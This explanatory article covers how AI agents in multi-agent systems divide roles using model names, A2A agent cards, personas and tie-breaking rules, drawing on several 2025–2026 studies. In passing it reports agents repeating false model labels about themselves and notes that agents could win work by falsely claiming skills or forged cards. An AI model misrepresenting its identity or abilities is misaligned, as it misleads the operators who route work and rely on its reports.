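# How AI agents assign roles to one another by model identity, provenance and persona

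## What can one AI agent see about another, and what counts as a role?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. Developers build these systems for jobs that are difficult for a single agent, such as writing a large piece of software, and they increasingly mix models from several companies. The group then needs a way to decide which agent plans, which one writes and which one checks. That decision often depends on what can be seen about each agent: the model it reportedly runs on, the organisation that published the model, or the character and job title in its instructions.

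### Agents, roles and markers

Here, an agent is an AI model running with instructions, memory and tools, able to act over several steps. The model alone takes in text and returns text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how an agent works as a loop. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant material from its memory, reasons about both, forms a plan, acts through a tool, and writes the result to memory before the next round. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and still differ in what they know and what they can do. An agent can also keep its name and memory when its operator replaces the model.

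Suppose a small company assigns three agents to build a password-reset page for its online shop. The planner breaks the job into steps and runs on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The coder writes the page and runs on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which anyone can download. The reviewer checks the page for mistakes before it goes live and runs on Google's Gemma. Qwen, GPT-OSS and Gemma are model families, or lines of models.

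A role, such as planner, coder or reviewer, is the part of the joint work for which an agent is responsible. Qi and colleagues distinguish a role from a task. Writing the function that emails the reset link is a task that ends when the function works, and an agent in the role of coder takes on many such tasks. They write the allocation of roles as a function, *z<sub>i</sub>* = ρ(*a<sub>i</sub>*), where *a<sub>i</sub>* is an agent, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the role it receives and ρ is the rule that matches one to the other. Whoever applies the rule can use only what they know or can see of an agent. Any visible feature that distinguishes one agent from another is a marker, whether or not it is accurate.

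### Who decides the roles

In many systems the designer fixes the roles before work starts, usually by writing separate instructions for each agent. ChatDev, which imitates a software company, has agents for planning, coding and testing. MetaGPT has product managers, architects and engineers who pass documents to one another. Designers who picked the models themselves have little need of markers because they already know which model is running where. Qi and colleagues say that fixed roles keep responsibilities clear but are rigid when the job changes halfway through.

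Alternatively, an orchestrator can assign the roles during the work. An orchestrator is a program, either ordinary code or an AI agent, that hands out tasks to the other agents. In the password example, it would receive the company's request, look over the available agents, send the planning to one and the coding to another, collect the results and decide what happens next. It can keep track of the whole job, but Qi and colleagues warn that it can become a bottleneck as the group grows, and a single point of failure. It may also have to choose among agents that its designer never built or tested, and markers matter a good deal in that choice.

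Finally, the agents can settle the roles among themselves. In AgentNet, one of the systems in the survey, each agent decides whether to do a piece of work or pass it to a peer. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven working models into a group chat with a project brief, in most runs for a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a three-month deadline. The standing instructions gave each agent only its own nickname and the names of the others. Nobody assigned roles, yet the agents came to differ measurably in how often they took the lead, agreed, exchanged pleasantries or went into technical design. These differences in conversational habits don't amount to a division of responsibilities, and El Kandoussi did not measure the quality of the resulting plans.

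Agents can also assign a role by explicit vote. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents voted for a leader, and a candidate won only with at least three quarters of the votes. The paper also cites a case that the evaluation organisation METR investigated in August 2026, in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and assignments that nobody had designed.

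Real systems often combine these arrangements. Qi and colleagues classify ChatDev and MetaGPT as hybrids because the agents carry out their own parts within the constraints of a central procedure.

### Model identity

The most obvious marker is the peer's model. An agent may see the model's family (such as Gemma), its version, or only how the peer relates to the agent, as when the agent's instructions describe the peer as "a copy of you".

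Del Giudice and colleagues point out that in ordinary systems these are configuration details that nobody meant as guidance for the agents. They reach the agents anyway, through system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before any message arrives), agent names and message headers, which identify the sender. In their experiments, an agent's instructions labelled it, for example as "a Gpt agent", and its list of peers gave a model family after each name, as in "agent_0 (Qwen)". In the unlabelled version, the agents saw only the numbered names.

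A name can be the only information one agent has about another's identity. El Kandoussi ran some groups with names like "Agent-A" and others with real model names like "GPT-OSS 120B". A real model name can indicate a brand, a family and a size ("120B" means 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). El Kandoussi acknowledges that his design cannot separate these signals, so if agents react to such a name, it is hard to know which part they are reacting to.

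Even without a label, an agent's messages carry some information about its model family. Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to its peers' raw messages, and it was slightly higher for messages from the same family. The difference was at most 0.07 nats (a unit of log-probability) per character, so this trace of style is real but weak compared with a name in the prompt.

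### Provenance and the agent card

An agent's provenance is who built, published or operates it, and the evidence for this. The builder, publisher and operator can be different parties. Google trains Gemma, but a software firm might build a reviewer agent on top of it and a hosting company might run that agent. In El Kandoussi's experiment, the company Groq served all the models, although several developers had trained them.

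Provenance may never come up inside a single company's system, but it becomes important when an agent delegates work over the internet to an agent run by a stranger. The main way to convey it there is the agent card, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's name, publisher and skills so that others can find it. The card is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025 for delegating work between agents. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that version 1.0 froze in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. An agent's operator publishes the card at a fixed location on its web domain, where any other agent can fetch it. Clients can also get cards from a registry or from a list a developer wrote in advance.

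Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the format field by field. The main entries are these:

| Field | Required? | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Yes | A readable name, such as "Recipe Agent" |
| Description | Yes | Free text on what the agent is for |
| Version | Yes | The version of the agent |
| Provider | No | The organisation behind the agent and its web page |
| Skills | Yes | For each skill, an identifier, a name, a description and keywords; sample requests are optional |
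| Capabilities | Yes | Protocol features, such as streaming of partial results |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Where to reach the agent and in which technical format |
| Security schemes | No | How to log in |
| Signatures | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card |

There is no field for the underlying model. A publisher could still write "runs on Gemma" into the description, but the omission fits the protocol's design. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque: a client gets no view of its model, memory, tools or internal plan. (The protocol does have a field called "role", but it only records whether a message came from the client or the server.)

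The client does get the list of skills. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* page describes client agents reading the card to judge whether a remote agent suits a given task. Ghumare advises developers to treat the sample requests as closer to product copy than to documentation, because a routing agent reads the skills when it decides whether to send any work. If the company in the example wanted to hire an outside reviewer, its orchestrator would be choosing partly on the basis of text written to promote the agent.

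### Persona

A persona is a character, personality or profession that a developer gives an agent in its instructions. The reviewer's persona might be a suspicious security engineer with twenty years of experience, while its role is to check the code. The company could remove the twenty years of experience without changing the reviewer's role, or give the same persona to the planner. Job titles are harder to classify, since "lead architect" both assigns a piece of work and suggests some standing in the group.

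Personas matter most when an agent can see little else about the others. Qi and colleagues describe many systems in which all the agents run on the same model and differ mainly in their prompts. CAMEL, for instance, creates an "AI User" and an "AI Assistant" from one model, so a model-family label can't distinguish them.

A persona starts out in an agent's private instructions. Other agents learn of it when the developer also puts it in the agent's name, in a message header or on its card, or when the agent introduces itself in character. A persona can therefore change how an agent behaves without its peers knowing why. Peers can also treat an agent differently because of a title that its own instructions never mention.

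### Tie-breaker or evidence of ability

People use markers either to settle an arbitrary choice or to judge ability. At a meeting where nobody minds who speaks first, the chair may go alphabetically by surname. The surname has nothing to do with how well anyone speaks, and a guest who signed in under a false one still has a place in the order. A patient who chooses a dentist by the diploma on the wall is treating it as evidence of skill, so a forged diploma may leave the patient with a bad dentist.

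Agents can also use model family names as a tie-breaker, even if the names are wrong. Suppose the planner, the coder and the reviewer all notice a broken file and start to repair it, overwriting one another's work. They could avoid this with a rule that the agent whose family name comes first alphabetically does the repair, which here would be Gemma. If somebody had swapped the labels of Gemma and Qwen, a different agent would do the repair, but there would still be exactly one. The labels must differ between the agents, and all the agents must see the same assignment of labels. Otherwise, two agents might both conclude that it was their turn.

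Now suppose the company gives security review to Gemma because Gemma did well in earlier tests. The company is then using the label as evidence of ability. If the labels were swapped, the work would go to the wrong agent and nothing would reveal the mistake. Even a correct label is poor evidence if the tests covered an older version of the model or a different kind of code.

Some markers suit only one of these uses. Del Giudice and colleagues checked their results by replacing the family names with colours such as teal, coral and maroon, and the groups still split along the visible labels. Knowing that an agent is "teal" can decide who goes first, but it doesn't indicate who writes better code. A family name can serve either purpose, so an agent that defers to "the Qwen agent" may be following a convention or judging skill. A false label makes the judgement of skill less reliable but doesn't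 affect the convention.

### Why a label and the truth can come apart

A marker is usually a piece of text, and often nothing connects it to the model except the care of whoever typed it. Del Giudice and colleagues, for example, filled one blank in their prompts with the true model family, a false one or a colour, without changing the model.

A label can be wrong without anyone lying. An operator may replace the model behind a service without changing the name, and an A2A client has no model field that would show the change. Names can also be ambiguous. El Kandoussi's pool included an agent listed as "DeepSeek R1", whose technical identifier was deepseek-r1-distill-llama-70b. That is one of Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own R1 model, so either family name could be justified. Groq had also withdrawn the model by the time of the experiment, and every call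 to it returned a shutdown notice. El Kandoussi kept it in on purpose to see how the other agents would react to a failed one, but a name with no working model behind it could easily stay on a roster through neglect.

Claims about skill are even harder to verify. A signature on an agent card can show that the holder of a particular key approved the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is good at reviewing code. An honest publisher can sign an optimistic description, and a dishonest one can forge a card. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) counts A2A among the attack surfaces of agent systems. A persona describes experience the agent never had, such as the reviewer's twenty years. The description may still make the agent more careful, but that needs to be tested.

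Asking an agent what model it runs on is a poor way to check its label, because the answer tends to come from the label. Del Giudice and colleagues asked four models which family they belonged to, twenty times per model in each condition. With no label in the prompt, the models named their own family in 35% of answers. This count is slightly strict, since it scored Gemma's answer "Gemini" as a miss. With a false label in the prompt, the models repeated the false family in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%.

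## Why do identical agents need a marker to divide work?

Two agents that run on the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same choices, which causes trouble when the work calls for different ones. Suppose the company with the password-reset page adds a second coder, a copy of the first, and two jobs are open: the page itself and the function that emails the reset link. If both coders judge the page more urgent, they both write the page and nobody writes the function. The process by which agents that reason alike come to act differently is called symmetry breaking, and a marker is one way to start it.

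Anthropic saw the problem in experiments with groups of agents running on its model Claude. Its Frontier Red Team published the experiments on August 13, 2026, according to the blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). In one run, 30 agents had to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop", the company blog hyrax.dev reports. (A branch is a separate line of work in the version-control system git, identified by its name.) The agents hadn't coordinated, and nobody had suggested the name to them. The run shows how specific the overlap can be, but one run with one model can't show how much a mixed team would have helped.

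### Identical machines cannot elect a leader

Computer scientists studied this problem decades before language models. In 1980 Dana Angluin asked whether a network of processors that run the same program and have no names can elect a leader, so that exactly one processor becomes the leader and all the others know they are not. On a ring, where each processor exchanges messages only with its two neighbours, no deterministic procedure can do this.

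The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof. All the processors start in the same state, and in each round they send messages, receive messages and compute. Processors in the same state send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages, and the same computation leaves them in the same state again. This holds after any number of rounds. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all of them do so at the same moment, whether or not they know the size of the ring.

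The shape of the network matters, though. In a star, the central processor is linked to all the others, and it can lead because it has the most links. According to *Symmetry breaking in anonymous networks characterizations*, Angluin's general condition concerns networks that look to each processor like a smaller network. For example, a ring of six looks the same from the inside as a ring of three. An orchestrator in the middle of a team of agents resembles the centre of the star, so its position settles who hands out the work without anyone needing to check model names.

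In 1981, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh found another solution, in which the processors choose a leader at random. Each one draws a random number and sends it round the ring, and the processor with the highest number leads. If several tie for the highest, those draw again. The processors need to know the size of the ring, and the number of draws has no fixed limit, although a long run of ties is very unlikely. The random number is itself a marker, used only to break the tie between identical processors.

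Language-model agents don't fit Angluin's theorem exactly, because a model normally picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so two copies with the same prompt behave much like Angluin's processors. At higher temperatures their choices can differ, but they may not differ often enough to divide the work, and the same randomness could keep the agents from acting together on a job that needs both of them.

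### Matching is easier than splitting

People are often good at making the same choice without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with what he called focal points, options that stand out to everyone. In one of his games, two players win a prize only if both name heads or both name tails, and most people name heads.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that a game two players win only by naming different sides of a coin is much harder in practice than one they win by naming the same side. Game theory that ignores labels treats the two games as equivalent. Heads stands out to both players, which helps only when they need to match. When they need to choose different sides, they need some difference between themselves, such as their names, to decide who takes heads.

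In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that social categories such as gender break ties in human societies when people have to take different roles. Suppose two players each choose to lead or to support. If they choose different roles, the leader gets 2 and the supporter gets 1. If they choose the same role, both get 0.

Suppose first that the players have no visible differences, and each leads with probability *p*. A player who leads gets 2 if the other supports, which averages 2(1 − *p*). A player who supports gets 1 if the other leads, which averages *p*. These averages are equal when *p* = 2/3, and neither player then has a reason to change. Each gets 2/3 on average, and both choose the same role in five meetings out of nine.

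Now give every player one of two visible types, A or B, in equal numbers, and a shared rule that type A leads when the types differ. When two players of the same type meet, they are back in the first situation and expect 2/3. The averages are:

- Type A: ½ × 2 + ½ × 2/3 = 4/3
- Type B: ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 5/6

Both types do better than the 2/3 they had before, but A gains four times as much as B. The arrangement is stable even though it favours A, because a type-B player who tries to lead against a type-A player gets 0 instead of 1. This inequality can arise and last even if nobody believes A is better at leading or dislikes B.

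Purely for breaking ties, a unique number for each agent works better than a model family, because a type only helps when the players' types differ. If everyone is type A, the average payoff falls back to 2/3. Likewise, the label "Qwen" doesn't help a team that runs entirely on Qwen. If each player instead had a unique number and the lower number led, every meeting would succeed and the average payoff would be 1.5, compared with about 1.08 under the two types.

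O'Connor's players each want the better role. That fits agents working for rival companies more closely than agents on one team, where only the joint result counts. Even on one team, an arbitrary rule could mislead people later. If "the Qwen agent leads" was adopted only to break ties, someone reading the logs might take it as evidence that Qwen agents lead well.

### The limits of chance

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, worked out how far chance alone can take a group of identical agents. *N* agents each choose one of *K* targets at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices. Because nothing distinguishes them, they all draw from the same probability distribution, in which target *k* has probability *p<sub>k</sub>*. The chance that they all choose different targets can't exceed

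(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*),

and they reach this limit only by choosing uniformly, with every target equally likely. The chance that they all choose the same target is the sum of *p<sub>k</sub><sup>N</sup>* over the targets. That can reach 100%, if all the probability sits on one target.

When two agents each choose uniformly among eight targets, they pick different targets 87.5% of the time and the same one only 12.5% of the time. If both always choose the first target, they meet every time. No single distribution is good for both separating and meeting. Separation is also harder in larger groups. Five agents choosing among eight targets all pick different ones at most 20.5% of the time.

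The risk of a clash also grows over a longer job. Suppose two agents must clear eight targets, two per round, so that they choose from eight, then six, four and two. Their chance of finishing without a clash is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. These limits hold for any model, prompt or temperature as long as the agents share one distribution.

A marker lets the agents have different probability distributions over targets. Yuan and colleagues measure how far apart two agents' distributions are with δ, which runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when the agents never choose the same target. Agents are guaranteed to separate only if δ = 1, and guaranteed to meet only if δ = 0, because their chance of meeting is at most 1 − δ. A fixed difference between them therefore isn't enough for work that requires both. The agents have to use the difference when they need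 to split up and ignore it when they need to act together.

### People and models on the same questions

In practice, language models are far from choosing uniformly. Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States and 16 language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 12 open questions that asked for things like a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One version of the instructions accepted any valid answer. Another offered a reward only for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third only for differing from it. Each person saw one version, while each model answered every question 50 times in every version. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses.

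They then calculated how often two randomly chosen answers agreed:

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed more when the prompt rewarded agreement and less when the prompt penalized it. But they were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Some models' copies rarely differed even when told to. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time under that prompt, about as often as under the other two versions.

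When told to differ, the models still often gave the same answers. The letter Q made up 33% of the letters they chose, and Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up 17% of the cities. The models' written reasoning in this version mostly favored choosing something obscure. That strategy would be sensible for one agent, but a copy that uses it arrives at the same obscure answer.

The models could easily list around 100 valid answers to most of the questions. When Ballestero and colleagues had them make such a list and then pick from it at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. Changing the temperature was less effective. The lowest settings raised agreement in all three versions, while the highest lowered it by an amount that wasn't statistically significant. At every setting, people were still better than the models at giving different answers, and the models were better at giving the same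 one.

Using two different models cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 9%, even though neither model was given a label. This benefit comes from real differences between the models, so it would remain if somebody removed or swapped their names. However, different models were also worse at matching.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy improved average results only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Models without built-in reasoning, however, did get significantly better at choosing different answers from their partners. Knowing that a partner is a copy is useful mainly as a warning that both might choose the same answer, because it doesn't tell either copy which answer to leave to the other.

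In a later addition to the study, the researchers gave personas to 14 of the models. They built 50 personas from the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of human participants, and told each model that it was playing for such a person. Across all pairs of models, the personas did not help the agents differ, and they reduced agreement when the agents had to match.

In the experiment, each model saw only its own persona and knew its partner only as "another person". A hidden persona can make an agent's choices less predictable, but it can't serve as a tie-breaker because the partner has no way to take it into account. The experiment therefore doesn't show that personas are useless for dividing work. It leaves open whether agents use each other's personas when they can see them, and whom they then trust.

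The main experiment has a similar limit. The partners had no names, numbers or other markers, so it measures how well agents split up without markers but can't show how much a marker would help. Each question also stood alone, so the agents had no second round to correct a clash. Many of the models are now one or two generations old.

### A title without a rule

Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a set of small coordination tasks, to test markers. In the simplest task, two agents have ten steps to collect eight coloured balls from a table. In each step, both agents reach for a ball at the same time, and they can't send messages. Both run on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the same prompt, except for the line that makes one the Leader and the other the Follower. In two other tasks, the agents survey areas from the air or search rooms in a house under the same rules.

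Each ball is either light or heavy. An agent gets a light ball only if the other agent doesn't also reach for it, while a heavy ball needs both agents at once. In the paper's terms, an episode with only light balls is competitive and one with only heavy balls is cooperative. A mixed episode has four of each. The agents succeed only if they clear the whole table.

At temperature 0, agents named Leader and Follower completed no competitive episodes, just like agents with no names. Both read in the prompt that their names were the only difference between them, but the prompt didn't specify which balls belonged to the Leader. Both agents saw the same table, reached for the ball that stood out most and collided. They then revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

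Identical agents can still collide when each predicts what the other will do and chooses something else. Researchers call this kind of prediction theory of mind. Suppose the first agent predicts that the second will take red, so it chooses blue. The second agent makes the same prediction about the first and also chooses blue, so both predictions are wrong and the agents collide.

In the standard version of this method, predictions were over 90% accurate on cooperative tasks, where the agents would mostly have chosen the same target anyway. On competitive tasks they were only about 30% accurate, and seeing the partner's earlier moves did not improve accuracy. The method still helped the agents separate, since even a wrong prediction can send them to different balls, but it also separated them when they needed to lift a ball together.

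The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, Theory of Scene, drops the prediction. Its prompt takes each agent through these steps:

1. Describe the scene, such as which balls remain.
2. Read the role. Does it already give each agent its own part of the work, or do both agents have access to the same targets?
3. Read the task. Does a target need everyone, does it need exactly one agent, or does it depend on an earlier stage?
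4. Work out a division for the whole team and take the part that goes with one's own role.

In one mixed episode, the heavy balls came first in the list, beginning with red. Both agents classified them as joint targets and planned to start with red. They planned to divide the list of light balls by role. When only orange, purple, pink and brown were left, the first agent reached for orange, the first one left on the list. Here the role mattered only when the agents had to split up, as the limits on δ require.

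These are the shares of episodes that the agents completed at the study's normal temperature of 0.7, with 150 episodes for each kind of task:

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the most useful action, with no prediction | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

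The improvement from 71.1% to 99.6% needs both a marker and a rule that uses it. Yuan and colleagues tested the need for a marker by keeping the Theory of Scene prompt but removing the difference between the agents. At temperature 0, success on competitive tasks fell to 0.7%, or one episode in 150. It was 92.7% when the agents were labeled "A0" and "A1", and 100% when they were labeled Leader and Follower.

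The title served only as a tie-breaker, since both agents ran on the same model and the Leader was no better at leading than the Follower. A designer who only wants to prevent collisions can therefore number the agents and leave model names out of the prompt. Agents might read model names as a sign of skill, or use such labels to form camps as the groups studied by Del Giudice and colleagues did.

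Theory of Scene looks less impressive as reasoning because the prompt tells the agents to put the targets in a standard order, take a share according to role and leave the rest to the others. The agents only have to recognise which kind of target they face and follow the instruction. On DivvyBench, they also hardly needed separate instructions for reading the role. Without those, success on competitive tasks was still 97.3%, because the names remained in the prompt. But without the instructions for reading the task, success on mixed episodes fell to 18%.

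The role reading mattered more in two other tests. In GovSim, where five agents harvest from a shared resource that can run out, removing it cut the average survival time from 85% of the game to 58%. In Overcooked, where two agents share a kitchen, removing it reduced the number of dishes delivered. Yuan and colleagues also gave the prediction method both new readings, but its average on DivvyBench rose only to about 79%, so the extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the whole advantage.

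DivvyBench exaggerates how much a competitive task needs a marker. Two agents that picked uniformly at random from the remaining balls would need about 5.7 steps on average and would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, which is almost as good as Theory of Scene. The language models did far worse without a marker, completing 11.3% of competitive episodes at temperature 1 even with the full Theory of Scene prompt. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor substitute for a real random draw, at least for this model. A random draw would be useless for the heavy balls, because the agents would almost never meet often enough.

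Another experiment showed why agents need to see the same thing. Yuan and colleagues gave one agent the list of targets in reverse order. For agents that simply took the most useful action, success on competitive tasks rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, because a different target now stood out to each agent, but success on cooperative tasks fell from 96.7% to zero. Agents with Theory of Scene succeeded on 99.3% of competitive tasks and 93.3% of cooperative ones, often by sorting the names alphabetically when they could not rely on the listed order.

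The method also worked when the agents ran on different models. An agent on Qwen completed every episode with a partner on Gemma 4 26B, and 98.2% of episodes with a partner on a smaller, weaker Qwen model. The difference between models also helped the older methods when the partner was Gemma, but not reliably when it was the smaller Qwen. A shared rule was more dependable than relying on two models to choose differently.

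In these experiments, the agents saw the whole scene, the targets were equally easy for both, and the prompt stated how many agents had to act on each target. In software projects, it is rarely that clear whether a job needs one agent or two. The experiments also didn't test choosing the better agent for a job, where it would matter whether the marker was true.

### Agents that look for their own rule

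*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph-colouring problem to test whether agents can find a way to separate if nobody gives them the rule. Each agent is a point in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 points and chooses one of two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. With an odd number of points and only two colours, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the best possible result is a single conflict.

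Agents can fail to split into different colours if each one switches whenever its neighbours share its colour. Suppose all the agents are red. Each sees red neighbours and switches to blue, then sees blue neighbours and switches back in the next round. They will repeat this forever if they all follow the same fixed rule. To break the cycle, some agents have to change colour while others keep theirs.

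Each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours, and could write private notes for the next round. Parsaee and colleagues ran each set-up five times for 15 steps. They scored the agents by how close the number of conflicts stayed to the unavoidable minimum of one, with 100% meaning one conflict throughout and 0% meaning no improvement on the start. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 57.5% and 72.5%, depending on the ring. The much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano never scored above 4.4%.

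The notes give some idea of how the o3 agents escaped. They usually began by planning to choose a colour their neighbours weren't using. After switching several times without success, some agents wrote that they should wait a turn and see whether a neighbour would solve the conflict. Because the agents didn't all adopt the same plan at the same time, some stayed still while others moved.

But a very simple rule did better. When each point had a 30% chance of reconsidering its colour in each round, the scores were between 75% and 83.2%. Even choosing colours at random came within four percentage points of o3 on the two smaller rings. The o3 agents were better at leaving a good arrangement alone, and they almost never made a move that increased the number of conflicts. But a group that is stuck can also score well on stability. GPT-4.1 Nano matched o3's 98.7% on the smallest ring while hardly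 solving anything.

LoopBench is weak evidence that language models can break symmetry without markers, because the prompt gave each agent an identification number and its neighbours' numbers. The agents also ran at temperature 1, so chance could have started the differences that they later turned into plans in their notes. Separating these explanations would require repeating the experiment without the numbers and at temperature 0.

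In a smaller trial on the ring of three, a GPT-5.1 agent did use the numbers. It proposed in its notes that in a repeated deadlock the "smallest id switches, larger ids stay". This is the same kind of tie-breaking rule as the alphabetical one for repairing a broken file.

Parsaee and colleagues also copied the strategies that o3 had developed into the prompts of a smaller model, o3-mini. It had consistently failed on the ring of three by itself, but with these strategies it broke out of the loop in two trials out of three. Three trials are too few to establish much, but the result fits DivvyBench, where a model that never succeeded by itself at temperature 0 did very well once its prompt included instructions for using the names.

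## How do system builders match models to roles?

On DivvyBench, it didn't matter which of the two identical agents had the title Leader. But a company choosing among Qwen, GPT-OSS and Gemma needs evidence of their abilities, because one of them may be a better reviewer than the others.

### Bids and job titles

In 1980, Reid Smith proposed the Contract Net protocol, an early method for dividing a job among networked computers. A computer with work to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts a description of the task, the conditions for bidding and a deadline. The other computers compare the task with their own resources and send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner can split the task and announce the parts, so a computer can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

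The manager needs no advance information about the bidders, but it has to rely on their bids being accurate. That is reasonable if one organisation built all the computers, but riskier among strangers on the internet, where a bidder can win work by falsely claiming a skill.

ChatDev and MetaGPT use fixed job titles instead of bids. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that ChatDev's designer must define every agent's skills and interactions precisely. The titles divide the work, but the agents often share one model, so different jobs usually aren't matched to different models.

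### MasRouter step by step

In *MasRouter*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a program of the same name that puts together a new team for each query. They gave it 26 written roles, six forms of collaboration and four models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. It works as follows:

1. Choose a form of collaboration, such as a debate or a chain in which each agent passes its work to the next.
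2. Choose the number of agents. MasRouter estimates the difficulty of the query between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the maximum team size of six and rounds up. A difficulty of 0.4 gives three agents.
3. Choose the roles one after another, taking into account the query, the form of collaboration and the roles already chosen.
4. Choose the models.

If *Q* is the query, *T* the form of collaboration and *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R<sub>k</sub>* the roles, the probability of a particular list of roles is

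P(*R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R<sub>k</sub>* | *Q*, *T*) = π(*R*<sub>1</sub> | *Q*, *T*) × π(*R*<sub>2</sub> | *Q*, *T*, *R*<sub>1</sub>) × … × π(*R<sub>k</sub>* | *Q*, *T*, *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*k*−1</sub>).

Suppose that, for a coding query, the first role has a 50% chance of being "programmer" and, if it is, the second role has a 40% chance of being "tester". A two-agent team then has a 20% chance of being a programmer followed by a tester.

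MasRouter calculates these probabilities from written descriptions. A small language model turns each description into a list of numbers. MasRouter compares that list with the numbers for the query and the team so far, and gives closer matches a higher probability.

The models have descriptions too, but the published formula for choosing them uses the average of all the roles in the team, so every agent has the same chance of getting a given model. If the programmer has a 30% chance of running on Claude, so does the tester. MasRouter picks a mix of models that suits the team as a whole, but assigns them to roles at random instead of matching each model to a role.

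MasRouter is trained on questions with known answers to maximise the expected value of *U* − λ*C*, where *U* measures how well the team answered, *C* is the cost of the answer and λ sets how much cost matters. Training makes teams that score well more likely to be chosen for similar queries.

### Results and costs

These are the results on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with the cost of running each method on the test:

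| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 72.2% | $0.14 |
| RouterDC, which picks one model per query | 75.2% | $0.15 |
| AFlow, which searches for a good workflow, on GPT-4o mini | 82.2% | $1.72 |
| MasRouter | 84.0% | $1.04 |

MasRouter averaged 85.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 84.2% for AFlow on GPT-4o mini and 82.4% for RouterDC. It was cheaper than AFlow but cost about seven times as much as RouterDC on MBPP. Training it on the mathematics benchmark MATH cost $3.56, compared with $21.75 for AFlow.

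When Yue and colleagues used MasRouter only to assign models within two existing multi-agent systems, it mostly saved money. Accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Costs fell by 12% to 25% compared with the cheaper single-model version of each system.

They also replaced one decision at a time with a random choice:

| Random choice of | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
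| Nothing | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| Roles | 94.7% | 73.0% |
| Form of collaboration | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Models | 93.4% | 71.1% |

Random roles hurt performance the least on both tests. The loss on MATH was about 12 of 519 problems, and the published results don't show how much accuracy varies between runs. The roles also overlap a lot. MasRouter set up a chain of a "Mathematician", a "MathSolver" and a "MathTeacher" for a question about how many pieces of pie some guests had eaten. Swapping those titles is unlikely to matter much.

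### Testing a model in the role

MasRouter's model descriptions include benchmark scores, which measure how a model works alone and may not predict well how it works in a team. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world images. Working alone, Mistral's model Pixtral got 70.3% right and Claude 3.5 got 63.6%. Pixtral lost this lead in debates where one agent argued for an answer, one argued against it and a third judged. Accuracy was 62.2% with Pixtral in all three roles and 63.4% with Claude in all three.

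In the Meta-Debate method, models audition for roles on every question. Each model writes a sample for each role, and all the models, including the one that wrote it, score the sample from 1 to 5. The model with the highest average gets the role, and one model can win several roles. In one audition for the opposing side, a model got a 2 after agreeing with the answer it was supposed to challenge.

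On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, debates that assigned roles by audition reached 59.2%. Using the best single model in all three roles gave 54.2%, and three random assignments of models to roles scored between 50.7% and 55.6%. But with three models and three roles, the audition takes nine samples and nine rounds of scoring before the debate starts. One criterion for the first role is also whether the sample answers the question correctly, so some of the gain may come from finding the right answer early rather than from a better match between model and role.

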